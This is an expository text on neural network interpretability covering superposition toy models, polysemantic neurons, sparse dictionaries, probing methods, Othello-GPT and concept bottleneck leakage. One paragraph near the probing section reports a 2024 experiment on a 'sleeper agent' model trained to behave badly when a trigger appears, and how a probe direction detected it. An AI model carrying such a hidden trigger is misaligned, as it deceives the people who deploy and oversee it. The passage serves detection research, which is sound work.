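The word "feature" has no settled definition, and different papers use it for nearly all of these. This matters because counting a neuron's features requires deciding what counts as one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, any property that people understand, would exclude a chemical structure that nobody understands yet, even if a network used it to predict how proteins fold. They leaned towards the third, which counts something as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it, and admitted that this is slightly circular. A footnote in the essay *superposition is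 not just neuron polysemanticity* offers no definition, and its writer knew of none in the literature.

### A neuron for cats and cars

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (*Zoom In*, 2020) spent thousands of hours studying neurons, mainly in an image classifier called InceptionV1, and found many of them easy to name. Some neurons in an early layer respond to curves, each at a different angle. The team checked this with synthetic drawings, and by rotating pictures until one neuron stopped responding and the next one started. They also built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the learned ones.

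One neuron in a later layer was harder to name because it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The researchers studied it with feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise a neuron's activation. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the researchers concluded that the neuron was not responding to "some subtle shared feature". Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

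Polysemantic neurons make it harder to interpret a network's weights. A weight from a neuron for wheels to a neuron for cars is easy to interpret. But if each neuron has five meanings, the weight stands for 25 possible connections, and its value can't show which of them matter.

Olah and colleagues also proposed a cause. They had traced a car detector whose output seemed to spread into neurons for dogs in the next layer. They thought the network was probably spreading features over many neurons to represent more features than it had neurons, and they called this superposition.

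### Fitting more features than dimensions

Nobody knew the true features of InceptionV1, so this was a guess. Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks ever do this, using very small networks and made-up data whose features they had chosen.

Each input is a list of *n* numbers, and each number is a feature. It is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, fewer than *n*, and tries to rebuild it:

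h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the table of weights W gives one feature's direction in the *m*-dimensional space. The network reads the features back using Wᵀ, the same table with rows and columns exchanged, so it stores and reads each feature along the same direction. The constants b shift the results before they go through the ReLU. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, with errors on more important features counting more.

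With two features and one dimension, the network could keep one feature and drop the other. It could also store them in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1. The input (0.6, 0) then becomes h = 0.6. Multiplying h by the same weights gives (0.6, −0.6), which the ReLU turns into (0.6, 0), the original input. The input (0, 0.6) also comes back correctly. But (0.6, 0.6) becomes h = 0 and comes back as (0, 0), so the network loses both features whenever they are equally active.

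The loss from storing both features depends on how often they are active together. Suppose they are equally important and each is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. Storing both in opposite directions gives an average loss of p²/3. Dropping one and always guessing its average value gives p/3 − p²/4. If the features are always active, the loss is 0.33 for storing both and 0.08 for dropping one. If each is active a tenth of the time, the loss is 0.003 for storing both and 0.031 for dropping one.

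When Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and importance of the features, the trained networks switched abruptly between such arrangements, as their formulas predicted. Without the ReLU, the −0.6 would remain in the output as an error, and storing more features than there are dimensions would never be worthwhile.

They also trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

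Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is fully active and every direction has length 1, the reading is 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and about −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings. The readings of 0.31 are interference, which the network can reduce by adding negative constants and making the directions slightly longer. Overlaps can be much smaller in spaces with many dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

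Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's direction, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 of a dimension. A feature in a pentagon gets 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 2/5. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions like these, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The researchers suspected that some of this neatness was specific to the toy model.

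Which features overlap depends on how often they occur together. Features that never occur together tend to end up in opposite directions, where they interfere with each other least. Features that usually occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room. If there is room for only one direction, the network stores the sum of the two features and discards their difference, so naming that direction after either feature would be only half right.

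These experiments show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove that there is superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a network that multiplies two numbers using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. A neuron that tracks x + y is active when either number is large, so it seems to have two meanings, even though the network has only two variables to store and enough room for both.

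A commenter on the essay suggested another possibility, that the researcher lacks the right concept. For example, a direction that tracks entropy would respond both to warmer gases and to the mixing of two different gases, and somebody who had never studied thermodynamics might call it polysemantic.

### From neurons to dictionaries

If a layer holds more features than dimensions, rotating its axes cannot give each feature its own axis. Researchers then need more directions than there are neurons. This is the main reason the field moved to learned dictionaries of directions. Most of these come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active dictionary entries. Anthropic (2023) introduced its dictionary work by arguing that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

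Early results for neurons in language models were poor. OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activations.

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. It writes a layer's table of weights as a sum of simple components, each of which measures the input along one direction and adds one vector to the output in proportion to that measurement. For example, a table with the rows (2, 2) and (3, −3) can be split into one component that adds (x₁ + x₂) times (2, 0) and another that adds (x₁ − x₂) times (0, 3). The input (1, 1) gives (4, 0) using only the first component, and the input (1, −1) gives (0, 6) using only the second.

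The same table also splits into a component that reads only x₁ and one that reads only x₂, but then both inputs need both components. Parameter decomposition looks for a split in which each input needs few components. It doesn't label the components, so someone has to work out what each one does by studying the inputs that need it.

### A second look at the classic evidence

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had studied the cat neuron, changed his mind about it. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and others misread the evidence that turned the field away from neurons. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

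A newsroomamerica.com report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post …* (2026), summarises the researcher's new explanation of the neuron, that cats and cars share a V shape. Goodman's argument is a reason for some caution, because someone who looks for a shared property afterwards will always find one. But this explanation can be tested. If it is right, a V that belongs to neither a cat nor a car should activate the neuron, and a cat's face with the V obscured should not. The explanation would also have to account for the neuron's response to cats' legs.

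Cammarata also reinterprets the car detector that spread into dog neurons. If the network had stored the car feature there for later use, a later layer should combine those neurons to recover it. He says that none does, and that he knows of no other published circuit that spreads a feature across neurons and then recovers it.

He attributes the tangled late layers of InceptionV1 to its architecture. He retrained the network with later improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for particular cars in larger networks. If superposition were the cause of the tangling, the smaller networks should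 instead have had more neurons that mix unrelated things.

This is the strongest part of his case, although much of it depends on his own judgement of what is easy to interpret. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another image network, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' earlier finding that AlexNet's neurons were better than random directions.

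A "neuron pole" is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

The estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth recursive generalization and counts the result as one job with offshoots, though someone stricter might count two. He also notes that the percentage changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations, such as a Donald Trump neuron's response to MAGA hats.

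The same news report quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure could be right even if most neurons have one job, because someone could identify each neuron's job without knowing how the network works as a whole.

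### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

Researchers can interpret a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on the rest of the network. In a transformer, a neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a vector into words.

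One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It adds the word "John" when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one simple role when judged by its output, although its inputs make it look polysemantic and an automatic description of them does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that the vectors are rarely arbitrary mixtures, but it doesn't show that a neuron picks out one thing in the world. The tool and the evangelist share only a name, so no one could tell from this neuron which of them the model was processing.

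A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

In November 2026 Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped the situations in which a neuron is active by which other neurons drive it and which use its output, and called each group a mode. They found that most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but acknowledged that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

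They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given only a neuron's description, a model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. Suppose a neuron is active only for cities in Colorado and its description is "Colorado". Random passages rarely mention the state, so the description would score well despite being too broad.

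A harder test was to predict the activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Models also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results show that the descriptions carry information about strong activations. They are much less informative about weak ones.

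### How many neurons a model needs

Weak activations may be safe to ignore if they have little effect. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the neurons in a layer are divided into groups called experts and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, such a rise would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

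This shows that most of the model's predictions depend on a small share of the activations at any moment. It doesn't directly show what the neurons mean, since a neuron that responded to both poetry and dice could be strongly active on few tokens and still matter on each of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for one task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb should be "like" instead of "likes". They selected the neurons with the largest estimated effect on the verb choice as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. If the model normally scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and this gap is 0 with every neuron averaged and 3.8 with the circuit kept, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.8/4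 = 0.95.

About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly when all the other neurons were set to their average activations. Setting only those 200 to their averages almost eliminated the preference. These circuits were as small and as faithful as those made from SAE features.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAE features partly because researchers measured a layer's output after it was mixed back into the residual stream, which has no special axes. Using the activations just after the nonlinear step instead made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with SAE features.

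This removes an important argument against neurons, because a dictionary always loses some of the original activations when it rebuilds them. But a small circuit may be hard to interpret, and knowing that 200 neurons control a verb ending does not tell us what any one of them means. Arora and colleagues did find small groups of neurons for separate steps of a more complex task, which was to find the capital of the state that contains a given city. One of these steps was going from the city to its state, and changing the groups changed the answer.

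Whether sparsity makes whole models easier to understand is less clear. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, the study measured how many neurons the model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

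| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect one-word labels, a list of the labels for a single token would be longer than most novels. The circuits of 200 neurons are smaller because they only have to preserve one choice between two verb forms, while the 286,000 neurons cover everything that affects the next token.

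inneratom-ai also raised a problem with the Goodfire figure. Tigges and colleagues had left alone a shared expert that is active on every token. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together would bring the necessary share down to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, part of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert only certain kinds of token. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model. None of its measurements test whether each neuron has a single meaning, so they neither confirm nor refute Cammarata's 90% estimate.

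The Goodfire results could also depend on the choice of texts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked what those texts were and whether the results would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on familiar text may fail in the unusual situations where people most need to know what a model is doing.

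### Overlap in the residual stream

Neurons could be fairly free of superposition even if it is common elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that well-trained transformers use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites VPD, a parameter decomposition method, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If these layers had more features than neurons, one would expect more components than neurons.

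On this view, the connections between neurons would still be hard to interpret. In the pentagon, the directions of neighbouring features overlap by 0.31. If one neuron writes along one of these directions and a later neuron reads along the next, the weights connect them with a strength of 0.31, even if the two are unrelated. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that this would happen even with a perfect set of features. They call such connections interference weights, and define them as irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. They also still regard neurons as polysemantic.

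Directions also have problems, because the usual assumption that each one stands for a single feature, with the distance along it giving the feature's strength, can fail. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one.

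Hewitt's vectors show that a direction need not have the same meaning at every strength, and that the meaning of a sum need not follow from the meanings of its parts. A name chosen after testing a direction at one strength may therefore be wrong at another. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show how often a model's own activations behave this way.

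## Starting from a human concept and looking for it with probes

Someone who studies a neuron or a direction before naming it can easily pick the wrong name. A researcher can instead start by naming a candidate feature, then collect examples that have it and examples that lack it, and search the latent space for a direction that separates the two groups. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations while the network stays unchanged.

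### Training a linear probe

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the linear probe as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer, W and b are numbers the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, W is a single list of weights, and g can be 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the formula that turned a score s into a probability in the two-pixel network.

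Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer with two neurons encodes feathers. Three pictures with feathers have the activations (2, 1), (4, 2) and (1, −1), and three without have (1, 2), (3, 4) and (−1, 0). Neither neuron can separate the two groups on its own, because the first has activation 1 for one picture of each kind, and the second has activation 2 for one picture of each kind. But a probe with weights (1, −1) and b = 0 subtracts the second activation from the first, which gives scores of 1, 2 and 2 for the pictures with feathers and −1 for all the others. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that the picture has feathers, and −1 to 0.27.

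The researcher then tests the probe on new pictures. If two with feathers have the activations (3, 1) and (0, 1), their scores are 2 and −1, so the probe gets the second one wrong. If two without feathers have (2, 3) and (1, 3), it gets both right. The held-out accuracy is 75%, against 50% for guessing. The direction (1, −1) is now a candidate for the network's feature for feathers. A quicker way to find a direction is to subtract the average vector of the pictures without feathers from the average vector of those with feathers. For the training pictures, this gives (1.33, −1.33), which points the same way.

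Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, a variant of probing that also measures how a concept's direction affects the network's output. The vector is the direction from a linear probe, and the researcher calculates how fast the score for some class rises as the activations move along it. The last unit of the two-pixel network had weights 2 and −1 for *bird*. Scaled to length 1, the feathers direction is (0.71, −0.71), so moving one unit along it adds 2 × 0.71 + (−1) × (−0.71), or about 2.1, to the bird score. In a deeper network the effect differs from picture to picture, so the researcher reports the fraction of pictures for which it is positive.

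### When the probe learns the task

A probe has its own weights, and with enough of them it can learn a property from the labels instead of finding it in the activations. Suppose a language model's activations record only which word the model is processing. A large probe could memorise that *cat* is a noun and *sing* is a verb, and it would score well even though the model does not group words into nouns and verbs.

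Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. If *cat* happened to draw the tag for adverbs, then "adverb" was the right answer for every *cat*. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined

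selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real tags (97.3%) but much better on the random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the larger probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

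Judging probes by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which layer seems to encode a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probes might be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

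However, control tasks can rank probes wrongly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared ordinary probes of GPT-2 with a method that attaches no classifier. They put trainable vectors in front of the sentence and adjusted them until GPT-2 itself produced the right tag. They also tried every method on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, where a good probe should do badly.

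| Probe | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained copy, real tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| With hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

Prompting is the least selective of these probes. But on the untrained copy it barely beat the 12.6% accuracy that comes from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. A further experiment, meant to find out why the two tests disagree, ran the control task on the untrained copy. All three methods did much worse there than on the trained model. If the probe alone did the memorising, the choice of network should have made little difference. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations.

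The untrained copy is not a neutral test either, because prompting works through the network's own layers, and its failure there may only mean that it needs a working network. Li and her co-authors left open why prompting did so badly on random weights and so well on trained ones. Barez and colleagues still recommend reporting control tasks, using the simplest probe that will do, and repeating the analysis with different random starts. Low selectivity means that high accuracy is poor evidence that a property is present in the activations, but it doesn't show that the property is missing.

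### When the probe reads something else

Even a simple probe can pick up the wrong property. If most of the feathered animals in a collection of photos were flying, a direction for blue sky would separate the photos nearly as well as a direction for feathers. Testing the probe on held-out photos from the same collection would not reveal the mistake.

Language has a similar problem, because many words belong almost exclusively to one grammatical category. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a probe for grammar may mostly be detecting word identity. Their "encoding probe" reverses the usual direction by predicting the activations from a list of named properties. They measure how much of the variation in the activations it fails to explain, then remove one property from the list and fit the probe again. Suppose the full list leaves 40% of the variation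 unexplained. If this rises to 60% without word identity but stays at 40% without grammar, then grammar explains nothing that word identity doesn't already explain.

Shen and colleagues tried this on the text model BERT and on versions of the speech model wav2vec2, and found that grammar and vocabulary each contributed independently. Their method also measures different properties on one scale, which ordinary probes cannot do. In wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the two tasks differ in difficulty, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the speaker influences the activations more. However, the encoding probe can only control for properties on the list, so it would control for the blue sky only if that were listed.

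### Information that is present but unused

A probe can correctly identify what a network's activations contain and still mislead us about how the network works. Ravichander and colleagues showed this early on in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained networks on a sentence task, using some datasets where a property such as tense was useful and others where it could not help. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both kinds of network, so high accuracy did not show that the task required the property.

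Current models keep a great deal of information that an answer doesn't need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that take both images and text, and asked them yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Although the answer was a single word, linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost everything the team tested for, including the colours of background objects, with near-perfect accuracy. The main exception was the position of the object in the question. Layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to preserve what is already there. The extra information can also be useful, because a general-purpose model may have to answer a follow-up question about the background.

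In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found a case where the missing step affected the answer. Their prompts assigned a word to each of two keys, for example *apple* to the first and *banana* to the second, with filler text after each assignment. The prompt then asked for the first key's word. The filler repeated the wrong word several times. With 256 tokens of filler, the open model Qwen2.5-3B gave the right word in only 20% of trials.

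A linear probe trained on the final layer to predict the right word had an accuracy of 0.739 on held-out trials where the model had chosen a wrong word from about 50 candidates. Chance was about 0.02. On the same trials, a probe of a middle layer scored only 0.083, so the right word became easy to read late in the computation. The result depended heavily on the setup. Accuracy fell to 0.390 with 512 tokens of filler, and was 0.354 or 0.124 in a version where one key received several words in turn.

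This is good evidence that the right word can be decoded from a model that gives the wrong one. But calling the information "unused" may be too strong. A language model outputs the word with the highest score, and the information could have raised the right word's score without making it the highest.

For some purposes, such as raising an alarm, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave badly whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger. The experimenters took the difference between the average activations after a "yes" and after a "no" to the question whether the model was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour had appeared in the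 examples used to find it. To test a claim about how the model works, researchers usually go further and change or remove the information to see whether the output changes.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The best-known case of a probe built on the wrong human category comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

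In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. They used 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and gave the model neither the rules nor any description of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained without any of the games that begin on one particular square still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so the model had not simply memorised games.

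The researchers then looked for the board inside the model by training a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, not much better than the 27–29% for linear probes of an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model did represent the board, but in a way that was nonlinear "in an essential way".

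They also checked whether the model used this information. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified one square as a different colour, and then let the model continue. If the changed board had *N* legal moves, they compared these with the model's top *N* predictions and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. There were 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 for the model's original predictions. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

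In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model with different labels, which marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Probe accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

The reason is the same as in the earlier puzzle about equal and unequal pairs of numbers. Each disc can be described by a pair in which the first number is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if it is black's turn and 0 if it is white's. The disc is black for (1, 1) and (0, 0), and white for (1, 0) and (0, 1). No straight line separates the black pairs from the white ones, so a linear probe cannot get the colour from the two numbers. It can still recognise empty squares. About 53% of squares are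 empty, so a probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time, close to what the linear probes for colour achieved. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two numbers, and probably computed part of what Li and colleagues attributed to the model's representation.

The new labels fit the game better, because a move's legality depends on whose discs are whose and not on their colour. They also made it easier to change the model's behaviour. Instead of adjusting the activations step by step, Nanda and colleagues added one vector, the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", to the residual stream at each layer:

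x′ = x + αd

Here d is the direction and α sets its strength. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change, and removing a disc left 0.02. They also found attention components that attend only to every other move, as a model needs to do if it tracks the discs by player.

Nanda and colleagues took the case as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are obvious and accurate labels for the pieces on an Othello board, but the model represented a different variable, and a researcher had to think of that variable before a probe could find it. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a linear feature, since the model may have one that is closely related to the labeled feature.

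Besides "mine" and "yours", the same researchers found a linear direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, which nobody had expected. They also compared the first layer where the probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer where the model's predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions often became legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes got the whole board right, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so the model may combine the board with simpler rules that work when few squares are empty.

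Later studies support the main finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even in a single-layer Othello model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as working in two steps, first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. The results for late positions suggest this description is too simple for the end of the game.

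### Giving axes their names during training

Probes look for concepts in a latent space that nobody designed to make them easy to find. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) argue in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* that such a space may not separate concepts at all. For example, if pictures of beds lie around (10, 11) and pictures of aeroplanes around (11, 10), the directions from the origin to the two groups are almost identical, although the groups don't overlap. In an ordinary image network, the average similarity between examples of different concepts was about 0.74, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

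Their remedy, concept whitening, replaces one of the network's standard layers with two operations. The first, called whitening, subtracts the average activation vector and rescales the space so that every axis has the same spread and no two axes are correlated. Any rotation preserves these properties, so the second operation is free to choose the rotation that best fits the names. It picks perpendicular axes q₁, q₂ and so on to maximise

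Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · z over the examples of concept *j*)

where z is a whitened activation vector. This pulls the example pictures of aeroplanes, say, towards high values on the axis reserved for *aeroplane*. Training alternates between the main task and this alignment, and the later layers adapt to the new axes.

Chen and colleagues tried this on four standard networks that recognise types of place. One extra pass through the training data was enough, and accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the original. The average similarity between different concepts fell to 0.05. Rotating the axes in the Network Dissection experiment didn't reduce accuracy either, but there it made the axes harder to interpret.

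A reserved axis doesn't always represent the concept it is named after. When Chen and colleagues whitened the 16th layer, the pictures with the highest values on the *aeroplane* axis all showed aeroplanes. In the 2nd layer, they mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and a blue bed ranked higher on *aeroplane* than on *bed*. That layer cannot yet recognise an aeroplane, so the axis tracked the closest feature available. Whitening also makes the axes uncorrelated, but many properties in the world are correlated. If feathers and egg-laying usually occur together in the data, two uncorrelated axes cannot both track them exactly. The networks in these experiments also had only a few named axes each, so the remaining axes could represent anything.

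Concept bottleneck models are stricter, because they try to pass everything through named columns. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets out, one part of the network turns the input into a list of predicted concepts, and a second part predicts the label from that list:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Each training example includes its true concepts as well as its label, and the loss penalises errors in predicting either. The list ĉ is like a row of the animal table whose columns already have headings. A person can read it and correct a wrong entry to see how the answer changes. As with expert systems, though, somebody has to choose the columns and fill them in for thousands of examples.

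However, the predicted concepts are usually numbers between 0 and 1, which can carry information besides the concept they are named after. Suppose half the pictures show sparrows, half show penguins, and *feathers* is the only concept. The true value is 1 for every picture, so accurate predictions would not help tell the birds apart, and guessing would give a label loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. But the first part of the network could learn to output 0.9 for sparrows and 0.99 for penguins. Both numbers are close to 1, so the average concept loss is only about 0.06. The second part can then tell the birds apart by multiplying the difference by a large weight, and a weight of 100 reduces the label loss to about 0.01. If the two losses count equally, training will favour this arrangement, and anyone who reads the predicted values will see only that every bird has feathers.

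Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, Cᵢ is the true concept, Ĉᵢ is the predicted one, and Y is the label. In the bird example, the true concept provides no information about the label, while the prediction provides one bit. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the column for *young* carries the name of a basketball team, which helps the model to predict the label *male*. Leakage does not lower the model's accuracy, so it is easy to miss.

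*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the leakage to training that penalises wrong concepts, which pushes the columns to be sufficient but not minimal. A column is sufficient if it contains all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. One remedy is to round each prediction to 0 or 1 before the second part receives it. This would close the leak in the bird example by turning both 0.9 and 0.99 into 1. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains even with values of 0 and 1. For instance, a network can give a wrong value for a doubtful concept whenever that helps predict the label.

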